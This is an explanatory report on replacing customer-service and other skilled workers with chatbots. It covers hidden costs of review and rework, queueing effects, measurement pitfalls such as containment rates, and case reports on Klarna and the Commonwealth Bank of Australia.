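# Replacing skilled workers with chatbots: the evidence on quality, hidden costs and productivity

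## What it means to replace a worker with a chatbot, and how quality and cost are measured

A firm replaces a worker with a chatbot when it uses software to handle the conversations or write the documents or code that the worker used to, and then dismisses someone or leaves a post empty. Since 2023 many firms have done this or announced it, mainly in customer support but also in engineering, consulting, publishing and legal work. Managers expected the same work for less money. Whether they got it depends on how good the new work is and how many hours people spend checking and repairing it. Firms publish much less about either than about the number of conversations their software handles.

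### Models, chatbots and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word by training on a vast body of text. Developers run it over billions or trillions of examples, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes, and then train it further to produce output that people prefer or that a checker can verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. A chatbot is a system that converses. To make an AI agent, developers add tools such as a memory, a browser or access to company records, so that the system can carry out several steps with little human help. For example, an agent can issue a customer's refund instead of only explaining how to get it.

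Fluent text can be false because grammar is easier to learn than facts. Grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved for a simplified setting that the rate of invented answers after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces these errors, called hallucinations, but most of the popular tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining.

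A chatbot's wording often gives little warning that its answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models, once in full and once with the key reference removed. The models asked for the missing information in about a third of the incomplete cases and mostly answered the rest as if nothing were missing. Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think". The models were freely downloadable, ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and were well short of the strongest systems of 2026. Hallucinations have also become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The exact rates are therefore no guide to a current commercial product. Failing to ask for missing information still matters in customer service, where people write "it hasn't arrived"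 and a good worker asks which order they mean.

### Tasks and jobs

A job is a bundle of tasks, and software takes over individual tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the economic model that most research on automation now uses. In this model, a firm assigns each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. But one task can't substitute for another. A car assembly line, for example, has to both weld the chassis and install the brakes to produce a finished car, so a firm that automates nine out of ten tasks still needs someone to do the tenth.

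AI can substitute for a worker on a task, doing it in the person's place, or assist a worker, who still does the task and may use, change or ignore its suggestions. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has run trials of both. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on support workers who had an AI assistant, and *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that talked to customers itself. Good results from assistance do not carry over to substitution, because an assisted worker can catch a bad answer before the customer reads it. Assistance may still lead to job losses if each worker gets through more and the firm has no more work to give out.

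Customer support is an example of a job that can be divided into tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* describes the work as handling complaints, processing orders and answering questions. The United States had about three million of these workers in 2022. O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists fifteen tasks for the job. One such worker might work at an online shop for kitchen goods.

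In the morning, a shop's customer service worker tells people where their parcels are, explains the returns policy, changes addresses and writes a note on each contact. A chatbot can answer the questions, and an AI agent with access to the shop's systems can also change the addresses, write the notes and process ordinary refunds.

Around eleven, a man writes in because his replacement blender has also arrived broken, a week after the returns period ended. The rules do not cover his case, so she has to judge what is fair or find somebody who can. He is also furious, which is common. In O*NET's survey, 42% of representatives said they dealt with unpleasant or angry people every day. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* argues that a bot is at a disadvantage here, since most people will eventually accept a refusal from a person but not from a machine. That is a consultancy's judgement,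 but it would explain why some cases reach a human even when the bot's answer was correct.

Suppose four customers tell a customer service representative on the same day that the same kettle model trips the fuse. She tells the product team, and the shop stops selling it. O*NET's description of the job also includes this kind of work, such as ordering tests to find out why products fail and recommending changes to prevent future problems. A bot that treats each chat separately could correctly issue forty refunds for that kettle without anyone at the shop learning of the fault. The shop could use software to search the transcripts for repeated complaints, but someone would have to think of doing that and pay for it.

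Alibaba's system classed a chat as suitable for AI if it concerned a standardised problem, and in August 2024 fewer than 10% of chats qualified. Stronger systems can handle more. Whatever rule a firm uses, the harder chats are left to people, so comparing the bot's averages with the workers' averages will make the bot look better than it is.

### What firms publish and what they leave out

Firms like to announce the first three measures below. They often don't publish the other five, if they collect them at all.

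| Measure | What it counts | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of contacts that end without a person taking part | Customers who give up count as handled |
| Handling time | Time from the start of a contact to its end | It falls when customers leave early |
| "Equivalent of N agents" | The bot's contacts divided by the number one worker handles in the same period | It treats easy and hard contacts alike |
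| Repeat contact | Customers who return with the same problem | It depends on the time window, and on whether the firm links chat, email and phone |
| Escalation | Cases that the AI hands over to a person | A low rate can mean good answers or a well-hidden exit |
| Complaints | Customers who object to the firm or a regulator | Customers who leave quietly do not appear |
| Review time | Human time spent checking output before use | It vanishes into the working day unless staff log it |
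| Rework | Human work on output that the firm had accepted | It often lands on a different department |

Containment has critics inside the industry, including Ada, which promotes a rival measure and objects that the rate doesn't show whether the customer's problem was solved. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* lists contacts that only look fully automated: the customer abandons the chat, gets stuck in a loop of misunderstandings, asks for help in words the bot doesn't recognise, or gets an answer and then phones anyway. The rate can also understate how well a bot performs. A book chapter from Manning points out that transferring a call to a person is not always a failure, and for the man with the blender, a quick transfer is the best thing a bot can do.

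What a firm pays for a chatbot can depend on how success is defined. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 per "resolution" for its AI agent, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes two kinds of resolution. A resolution is "confirmed" when the customer writes something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. The firm therefore pays even when a customer leaves because the answer was frustrating. It can also pay when a customer asks for a person, if it has set Fin to collect details first and the customer then stops replying.

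The rules have safeguards that a containment rate lacks. Intercom does not charge when Fin detects frustration and hands over, or when the customer ignores a clarifying question, and it removes the charge for a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation. A post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), describes a remaining gap: the rules do not count an email three days later, or a phone call, as a return to the same conversation.

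An invented example shows how much the two sets of measures can differ. Suppose the kitchen shop gets 10,000 contacts a month, a worker handles 1,000, and the bot closes 7,000 without human help. The shop can announce 70% containment and the work of seven agents. The payments company Klarna made the same kind of announcement about its assistant, with a much larger number of agents. Now suppose that 1,400 of those 7,000 customers come back by phone and 700 give up. The bot has solved 4,900 problems, or 49% of all contacts. If a repeat call takes 50% longer than an ordinary one, the returning customers use the time of 2.1 workers. The 700 who gave up take up no worker's time, and they cannot be told apart from satisfied customers in the published figures.

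Customer ratings are a limited measure of quality. Perceived quality is how customers or readers rate the work, while measured quality is whether the work was correct or solved the problem. Wang and colleagues had data on both for Alibaba, in the form of a rating from one to five and a record of whether the customer made contact about the same issue within seven days. Only 17% of chats received a rating. On the chats that the AI could take, ratings dropped substantially while repeat contact changed little, so whether a manager judged the system a failure would have depended on which measure they used. Ratings can also overstate quality, since a customer may give five stars to a polite, confident answer about a warranty without knowing that it is false.

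Repeat contact also has a weakness as a measure, because the result can depend on the time window, and two firms that report it may be using different windows. *Generative AI in Action* counts returns within ten minutes separately from returns between ten minutes and three days. For one of its five groups of workers, the AI assistant raised the rate of returns within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points but had no clear effect on the rate of later returns.

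Other costs can't be assigned to a single customer contact. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that people have to keep evaluating, auditing and updating a deployed system for as long as it runs, because customers' questions, company policies and the software itself keep changing. Their economic model estimates this work at 5–7% of all labour in the long run. The figure rests on the model's assumptions rather than a count of actual staff, but the work is real and is seldom reported alongside containment rates. To calculate its net saving, a firm has to subtract the cost of this work, along with the costs of review, rework and errors that reached customers.

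### The counterfactual problem

Even a complete set of measures doesn't by itself establish what the AI changed, because nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same firm or task without it. Support costs may fall after a firm introduces a chatbot because sales fell and fewer customers wrote in. The firm may have planned the job cuts anyway and cited AI because it sounded better than weak demand. Service may get worse because forty experienced people left, which would have harmed it whatever replaced them.

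A fifth of the customers who used the kitchen shop's bot, 1,400 in all, contacted the shop again. Repeat contacts can also be common when people handle most chats. At Alibaba, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact at a time when people handled more than nine chats in ten. If the shop's own workers would have left just as many problems unsolved, the repeat calls are not a cost of the bot, and the saving is the full seven agents. Calculating the saving therefore requires the workers' repeat-contact rate as well as the bot's.

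Alibaba dealt with the problem by randomly assigning 647 support workers to two groups, based on employee number. In one group, 302 workers supervised the agent on suitable chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 workers continued to handle all their chats. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the 14 days before the launch and the 17 days after it. A sales promotion would have affected both groups alike, so it would not have distorted the comparison. Seventeen days is too short to show whether customers gradually leave, and because the workers stayed on as supervisors, the trial did not measure what a firm loses when workers leave.

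Estimates of productivity gains from AI vary with the kind of study. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments inside working organisations, and generally less in natural experiments, where circumstances rather than researchers decided who got the AI. Seven kinds of evidence are relevant to replacement, and much of that evidence concerns systems from 2023 to 2025, which were far weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

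- Theory explains how cheaper tasks can fail to make the whole work cheaper, but its conclusions depend on assumptions that only data can test.
- Case reports follow real firms through complaints and reversals, though reporters choose the striking ones and there is no control group.
- Surveys reach many firms at once and pick up costs that no ledger records, but they rest on memory and opinion, and on who chose to reply.
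- Experiments with assisted workers isolate the effect of the AI through random assignment, but a person still does the task, and over 70% of the experiments in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used simple, well-defined tasks.
- Experiments in which AI takes the worker's place test substitution itself, but they are few and short, and they usually keep people on hand for the failures.
- Tests on whole pieces of professional work compare a finished product with a professional's, but they leave out colleagues, follow-up questions and clients who change their minds.
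- Company and national data cover actual output, pay and employment over years, but they arrive late and mix the effect of AI with everything else that happened in the meantime.

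## Theory: how cheaper tasks can make the whole work slower or dearer

An AI system can write a reply for fifty cents that would have cost a firm ten dollars in wages. The firm saves less than $9.50 because it also pays people to check the replies and correct the wrong ones. The true saving is easy to calculate for a single task, but harder when many tasks wait for the same few people, because one bad case then delays all the others.

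### The saving on one task

The net saving on a task is the cost of the worker's time, less everything the firm spends when AI does the task:

Net saving = wage × manual time − (AI fee + wage × review time + escaped-error rate × (wage × rework time + outside loss))

An escaped error is a mistake that passes review and a customer, colleague, client or court finds later. The outside loss is what the error costs beyond the rework, such as a refund or the revenue lost when a customer leaves.

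Suppose a worker at the kitchen shop costs $40 an hour and takes 15 minutes to answer a written complaint, so each answer costs $10. If an AI system drafts the answer for $0.50 and a worker spends three minutes checking it, which costs $2, the shop saves $7.50. But each wrong answer that gets through costs $60, because it takes an hour of work to sort out and loses the shop a further $20. If 12.5% of answers go out wrong, the shop saves nothing. If 5% do, it saves $4.50 per answer, less than half the $9.50 a manager would expect by counting only the AI fee.

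As with repeat contacts, the workers' own errors count too. If 4% of their answers also led to a $60 mistake, the AI could get 16.5% wrong before the shop lost money.

Firms often know least about the outside loss. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore calculates how large the loss from an error would have to be before the AI was no longer worth using. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using as long as each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. A manager who can't estimate the exact loss from an error may still be able to judge whether it is more or less than ten hours of work.

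On longer work, review can use up most of the saving even if nothing goes wrong. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, estimated the saving for an expert who reviews the model's drafts and does the job personally if none is good enough. Experts took 404 minutes on an average task, graders took 109 minutes to judge a finished attempt, and GPT-5 took under five minutes per draft. Lijo calculated from these figures that an expert who reviewed every draft could work at most 3.6 times as fast, even if all the drafts were perfect. OpenAI had announced a figure of roughly 100 times, which counted only the model's time. *GDPval* estimated between 1.1 and 1.4 times once the time spent redoing failed drafts was included. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but the limit of 3.6 comes almost entirely from the time people spend reading,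 so a better model raises it only if people read less.

### How rework lengthens the queue

The net-saving formula prices an hour of rework at the wage, as if somebody were always free to do it. In most offices, the people who do the rework already have other work waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) calculates how this affects waiting times.

They start with review. Checking a draft for longer catches more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the one before. If 12 minutes of checking cuts the chance of an escaped error from 20% to 10%, another 12 minutes might cut it to 5%, so the first 12 minutes catch ten errors per hundred drafts and the next 12 catch five. In symbols, the chance that an error survives r hours of review is

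p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance of an error in an unchecked draft, p∞ is the chance that remains however long anyone looks, and κ is the reviewer's skill at finding mistakes.

A task that goes through the AI takes r hours of review and, if an error escapes, some further hours of rework. Most tasks therefore need very little human time and a few need a great deal. The average wait before anybody starts on a task is

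W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

where λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, C is the hours of attention the team can supply per hour, m is the average human time per task, and q is the average of the squared times, which mathematicians call the second moment. Queueing theorists have known this result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, since the 1930s.

C − λm is the team's spare capacity, and the wait grows without limit as it shrinks towards zero. Because q squares the length of each task, a five-hour task counts 25 times as much as a one-hour task. A long task delays more of the tasks that arrive behind it, and delays each of them for longer.

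In this hypothetical example, the team can supply one hour of attention per hour. A manual task takes an hour on average, with some spread (q = 1.25). An AI task takes 0.2 hours to review, and one in ten needs another five hours of rework. The average AI task takes 0.7 hours, 30% less than a manual one, but its q is 2.74.

| Arrangement | Average human time per task | Wait at 0.5 tasks an hour | Wait at 0.9 tasks an hour |
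|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 h | 0.63 h | 5.6 h |
| AI, same staff | 0.7 h | 1.05 h | 3.3 h |
| AI, staff cut by 30% | 0.7 h | 2.8 h | 25 h |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, the manual team is idle half the time, so a shorter average task helps little, while the occasional five-hour repair makes everyone behind it wait. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between faster tasks and longer waits the variance wedge. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team is close to its limit, so freeing 30% of its time shortens the wait by more than the long repairs lengthen it. With these numbers, the two effects balance at about 0.8 tasks an hour.

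The bottom row describes a firm that replaces workers. Its managers see that the average task takes 30% less time and cut 30% of the staff, which saves 30% of the wages. The remaining workers are exactly as busy as before, but their work now includes five-hour repairs, and customers wait on average more than four times as long as they did under manual work.

How far this applies to a real firm depends mostly on team size. Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as a single worker who finishes one task before starting the next. With a hundred times the staff and a hundred times the tasks, every wait in the table would be a hundred times shorter, so 1.05 hours would become 38 seconds. The wedge therefore matters much more to a firm where every contract has to pass one of two senior lawyers than to a call centre with hundreds of people, which can mostly ignore it.

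Bartolucci and Vivo also treat review and rework as one unbroken stretch, although a complaint about a wrong answer usually arrives days later. This makes little difference, because the 1.05 hours falls only to 0.98 if repairs arrive as separate jobs at random times. All the waits would be longer if work arrived in bursts.

### Why busy reviewers check less

The team could remove the wedge by checking more carefully. If another 12 minutes of review halved the escape rate to 5%, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour would fall to 0.60 hours, slightly less than with manual work. But according to Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer with a long queue has good reason to check less.

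In their model the reviewer glances at a draft and guesses how likely it is to contain an error. Checking it prevents some expected loss but keeps everything else in the queue waiting. The best rule is to skip any draft whose risk is below

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost to the rest of the queue of an hour of the reviewer's time, κ is again the reviewer's skill, and K is the loss from an escaped error. When the queue gets longer, θ rises, so the reviewer passes more drafts unread and spends less time on the ones that still get a look. In one of their examples, the AI starts producing risky drafts more often. The extra work raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, and the reviewer ends up approving, unread, drafts with nearly a one in three chance of being wrong.

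This result depends on K being fixed. If mistakes come back to the same overloaded team, an hour of repair next week delays the queue as much as an hour of checking today, so a longer queue stops being a reason to skip the check. The argument works best where the customer or another department, rather than the reviewer's team, has to deal with the mistake. This arrangement is common, but a firm can change it by having the team that approved an answer correct it.

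A similar thing happens when the AI answers customers itself and people see only the cases it hands over. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, modelled such a system. Engineers often assign a fixed cost to each handover, but with a fixed team the real harm is the delay to every other case in the queue. The best rule is then to hand over fewer cases as the backlog grows, which means letting the AI decide less certain cases. When the AI becomes less reliable, for instance because customers have started asking about a new product, the rule should instead send more cases to people. Both problems can occur in the same week. Wang and Rachev proved that beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no rule can both keep errors within a set limit and stop the queue growing indefinitely. A firm that has dismissed most of its support staff reaches that point sooner. The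 paper contains no data from a working firm, so it can't be used to estimate where that point lies.

### "So-so" automation

A firm may replace people even when doing so saves it very little. Suppose 12% of the kitchen shop's AI answers contain an escaped error, just under the break-even rate. The shop saves 30 cents an answer, or 3%. But its staff spend about ten minutes per complaint on review and rework instead of fifteen minutes on writing, so the shop needs a third fewer staff hours.

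Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call technologies like this "so-so". In their framework, automation displaces workers from the tasks that machines take over, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises output and creates work in the remaining tasks. The second effect can outweigh the first when a technology produces large savings, but a so-so technology displaces just as many workers while saving hardly anything.

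Acemoglu and Restrepo gave automated customer service as an example because it was "generally deemed to be low-quality". They were reporting a common opinion in 2019, when automated service mostly meant phone menus and scripted bots. Whether the label fits a language model of late 2026 depends on the size of its net saving, which has to be measured.

The saving also depends on the wage. If staff earn $15 an hour instead of $40 and nothing else changes, the kitchen shop's break-even rate falls from 12.5% to about 7%. Acemoglu and Restrepo make the same point about whole economies, where automation tends to bring large gains if labour is scarce and expensive but modest gains if it is cheap. A chatbot could therefore save money by replacing well-paid staff in one country but lose money, at the same error rate, by replacing an outsourced call centre in another.

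New kinds of work can offset the displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States by about 0.48% a year and that new tasks added 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017 the figures were 0.7% and 0.35%. Checking and correcting AI output is a new task, so it offsets some of the work that a chatbot removes. In the net-saving formula, this work appears as the firm's review and rework.

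### The weakest step

Most work consists of several steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *The O-Ring Theory* describes a firm whose product requires a number of tasks. The product's quality depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. If a refund takes five steps and each goes right 95% of the time, the whole refund goes right only 77% of the time. Even if the four easy steps always went right, the refund would still fail whenever the fifth did.

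The same applies to speed. If a legal team has one partner who can approve twenty contracts a week, software that drafts two hundred a week leaves the team's output at twenty. The partner may approve fewer, because there are more bad drafts to reject.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied Kremer's idea to AI. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can give more time to the others and do them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply together, this raises the value of the whole work, and the worker's income can rise too. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the popular indices of how "exposed" a job is to AI, which add up its tasks one by one, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

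This benefit depends on the firm keeping the worker. If the firm dismisses the worker as soon as the chatbot takes over the easy tickets, nobody has more time for the difficult ones, and the chatbot could lower quality instead of raising it.

A bottleneck can also disappear if a person doesn't have to check every step. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out that AI can do several steps in a row, with one check at the end. In one of their examples, a job has three steps, which the AI gets right 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the choice between a person and the AI is made separately for each step, people should do the first two, and the job takes 35.4 units of human time. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, sending it back until it is right, the job takes 15.6 units, even though the AI gets the whole job right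 only about one time in four.

The order of the steps matters as much as their number. One check can cover all the steps that AI does well if they are next to each other, but if they alternate with steps that need a person, each needs its own check, and using AI may not be worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use AI. Among workflows with the same share of suitable steps, AI did less of the work where those steps were scattered.

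Their calculation assumes that the person at the end notices every failure and needs no more time to check three steps than one. It therefore leaves out undetected errors, which cause the trouble in the queue. These assumptions may be close to the truth for software with good tests, but they often aren't for a market report, because a wrong figure that the AI picked up in the first step can look normal on the last page.

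### Better models and cheaper checks

Every loss described so far depends on how often the AI is wrong and how long it takes a person to find out, and AI developers are reducing both. Suppose the escaped-error rate on the kitchen shop's complaints falls to 1% and a ten-cent automated check replaces the three minutes of human review. The shop then saves $8.80 an answer, close to the naive estimate of $9.50. In the queueing example, at 0.5 tasks an hour, AI no longer lengthens the average wait once fewer than about 6.6% of its tasks need rework. If 2% need rework, the average wait is ten minutes, compared with 38 minutes for manual work.

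AI also seems to succeed on long tasks more often than multiplying the success rates of their steps would suggest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated AI output on tasks from their own kind of job and found it at least minimally sufficient in 60% of cases. When a task would have taken a person ten times as long, the odds of a sufficient answer fell by only about a quarter. If a long task were ten short ones in a row, each with a 70% chance of success, the AI would complete it 3% of the time, whereas the study's fitted curve implies about 64%. Raters can miss errors that a client would find later, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

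Lijo's model suggests that the costs won't all fall together. A reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and wants to keep the total cost down will check less as the AI improves. In Lijo's example, checking is worthwhile as long as more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves time, but about 0.85% of drafts still go out with a mistake. The customer sees fewer errors only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking altogether. A firm that buys a better AI and finds that complaints have not changed may therefore still be saving review time.

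A reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy does much worse, and this applies to AI reviewers too. In October 2026 Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs about company accounts, some with planted errors. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and Sonnet had the correct error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it mostly stopped looking up the figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

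The same experiment gives the optimists their best evidence. When no errors were planted, the smaller model that wrote the drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet check them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the checks found nothing. Copying figures from public filings is easy to verify, but it is real office work, and a firm that reviewed it would be wasting money.

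Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, doubt that cheap checking will work as well on harder tasks. They argue that the cost of producing work falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. When one AI checks another, the two may share blind spots, so the check adds confidence without catching the mistake. They also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and firms automate junior work. These arguments are theoretical, but a firm can test the one about blind spots directly. A related problem is that automated graders can disagree with experts. OpenAI's grader for GDPval matched them 66% of the time in 2025.

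Automated checks also need the constant upkeep that Ansari and colleagues describe. If the kitchen shop changes its returns policy in June, a test that the chatbot passed in March is weak evidence that it will answer correctly in November.

A firm can still cut too many staff when its AI improves. With rework on only 2% of tasks, the average task in the queueing example takes 0.3 hours of human time, and a firm might cut 70% of its staff to match. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the average wait is then 3.2 hours, because so few people are left to do the repairs. That is longer than the 2.8 hours in the table, where the AI made five times as many mistakes. A small team needs more people than the average suggests, and this becomes more tempting to forget as the AI gets better.

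### What would have to be measured

The pessimists and the optimists mostly agree on the formulas. They disagree about the numbers, and a firm could collect most of those itself.

The most important figure is the escaped-error rate, for both the AI's work and the workers' own. Measuring it means having someone check a random sample of finished answers from both, without knowing who wrote which. This needn't be expensive. If 5% of a sample of 200 answers are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 9%, which is precise enough for the kitchen shop to conclude that it is below 12.5%.

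Stopping human review altogether takes more evidence. For the shop's complaints, a $2 check that catches every mistake is worth having if more than one draft in 30 contains a $60 error. By Lijo's rule, the shop would need about 90 drafts in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was lower than that. If a mistake wastes ten hours, as in Lijo's example, it would need 352 drafts.

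Rework is harder to measure because the hours are often spent in another department. Surveys have relied on workers' estimates, but a firm could number each task and log every later hour under that number, including time spent on complaints, refunds and calls to the legal team. It would have to do this for months, because the queue depends on the few very long repairs, and a trial of two or three weeks may not include any. The firm also needs to know how busy its scarcest reviewers are, since the same AI lengthened the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour and shortened it at 0.9.

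The value of an automated checker depends mainly on how many of the AI's real mistakes it misses. A firm can estimate this by planting errors, but those may be easier to find than the AI's own. A better test is to run the checker on mistakes that customers or experts have already found and count how many it misses. If it misses most of them, it shares the AI's blind spots, and the firm still needs people to review the work. If it catches nearly all of them for a few cents each, it removes most of the hidden costs in this kind of work, and the firm's remaining problem is keeping enough people to fix the mistakes.

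## Case reports from customer service and personnel departments

Firms rarely publish error rates or rework hours, so outsiders have to rely on press releases, company accounts, union statements and the occasional lawsuit to judge how well chatbots have replaced workers, and these sources often disagree. Most of the well-known cases come from customer service, and a few come from personnel departments, where chatbots answer employees' questions.

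### Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced the first month's results of an AI assistant built with OpenAI. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprinted the figures. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as human agents and finished their business in under two minutes instead of 11. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

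The fall in repeat enquiries is the most informative of these figures because it measures quality. But Klarna gave no time window for it and did not say whether it had compared chats of similar difficulty. If the bot gets the easy questions, fewer people should come back. The figure of 700 is also hard to reproduce. Divided among 700 people, 2.3 million conversations a month is about 150 per person per working day, which would take more than 27 hours at 11 minutes each. Agents may have handled several chats at once, or most of the 11 minutes may have been waiting time.

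Most of the people whose work the assistant took over were probably not Klarna employees. Fortune (2024) noted that Klarna outsourced its customer service, so any job losses would have been mainly at its contractors. Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from about 5,527 people in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* says the company did this by not replacing people who left, but the trade publication Customer Experience Dive (2025) says it also laid off workers in 2024. The reduction covers every department, including marketing and engineering, so it can't be used to measure the chatbot's effect.

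Klarna's accounts are a better guide. Fintech Takes (2025), a financial technology newsletter, examined the prospectus Klarna filed before going public. Customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The cost fell by 16% in 2023, the year before the assistant launched, and by 15% in 2024, the year it launched.

The $37 million drop in 2024 is close to the $40 million that Klarna had predicted, but the cost had fallen even more the year before, without the assistant. The assistant may still have saved money, because Klarna may have made its easier savings in 2023, and the cost might then have stopped falling in 2024 if people had still handled all the chats. Like most company figures, Klarna's don't show what would have happened without the assistant.

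In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, on flexible hours, and promised that customers could speak to a person if they wanted to. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported that by September Siemiatkowski was saying Klarna might have gone too far in using AI to cut costs, at the expense of both service and product improvement.

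In the same month as the admission, Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had held steady and that its service was of "consistently high quality". Its service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). The admission and the statement to investors could both be true. If most customers have a simple question and get a quick answer, the average rating can stay level while the minority with a disputed payment or a missing refund get much worse service. Siemiatkowski didn't give a figure for the loss of quality, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

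Klarna had not given up on replacing workers with AI, although many people took the admission as a sign that it had. The assistant's workload did not fall, and the cost of service did not grow faster than the business. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna (2026) reported that by the end of that year its headcount was down 49% since late 2022, while revenue had grown by 104%. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) spent 14% more on customer service and operations than a year earlier, while the value of purchases rose by 18%.

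| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's work, in full-time agents | 700 (start of 2025) | 853 (November 2025) |
| Customer service and operations, second quarter | $51 million (2025) | $58 million (2026) |
| The same cost per $1,000 of purchases | $1.64 (2025) | $1.58 (2026) |

Klarna made a partial correction. It kept the assistant and gave it more work, but added people for the customers who needed them. The new recruits might not appear in Klarna's headcount if they are freelancers or work for contractors, but Klarna would still have to pay for their work, and its cost of service has not risen out of proportion to the business.

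The savings have slowed, however. The cost of service and operations per dollar of purchases fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2024, but by about 4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Klarna may be spending more on human support, or the assistant may already handle most of the contacts it can, but the accounts don't show which. They also contain no measure of quality. A new repeat-contact figure, calculated the same way as the 2024 one, would help show whether service has recovered.

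### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of them were on the bank's telephone enquiry line, where a new AI voice bot would take over. According to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bot was meant to triage incoming calls.

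The bank said that the bot was reducing calls by 2,000 a week, according to the union's account in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The union's members said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose the call volumes.

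In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the workers, who could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* also reports that managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last several months.

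The bank's claim and the union's claim can both be true. A bot can cut calls by 2,000 a week while the total still rises, if customers are calling more for other reasons. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's contact centre was receiving about 50,000 calls a day, so 2,000 a week was less than 1% of the total. Ordinary growth in calls could cancel out a reduction of that size within weeks.

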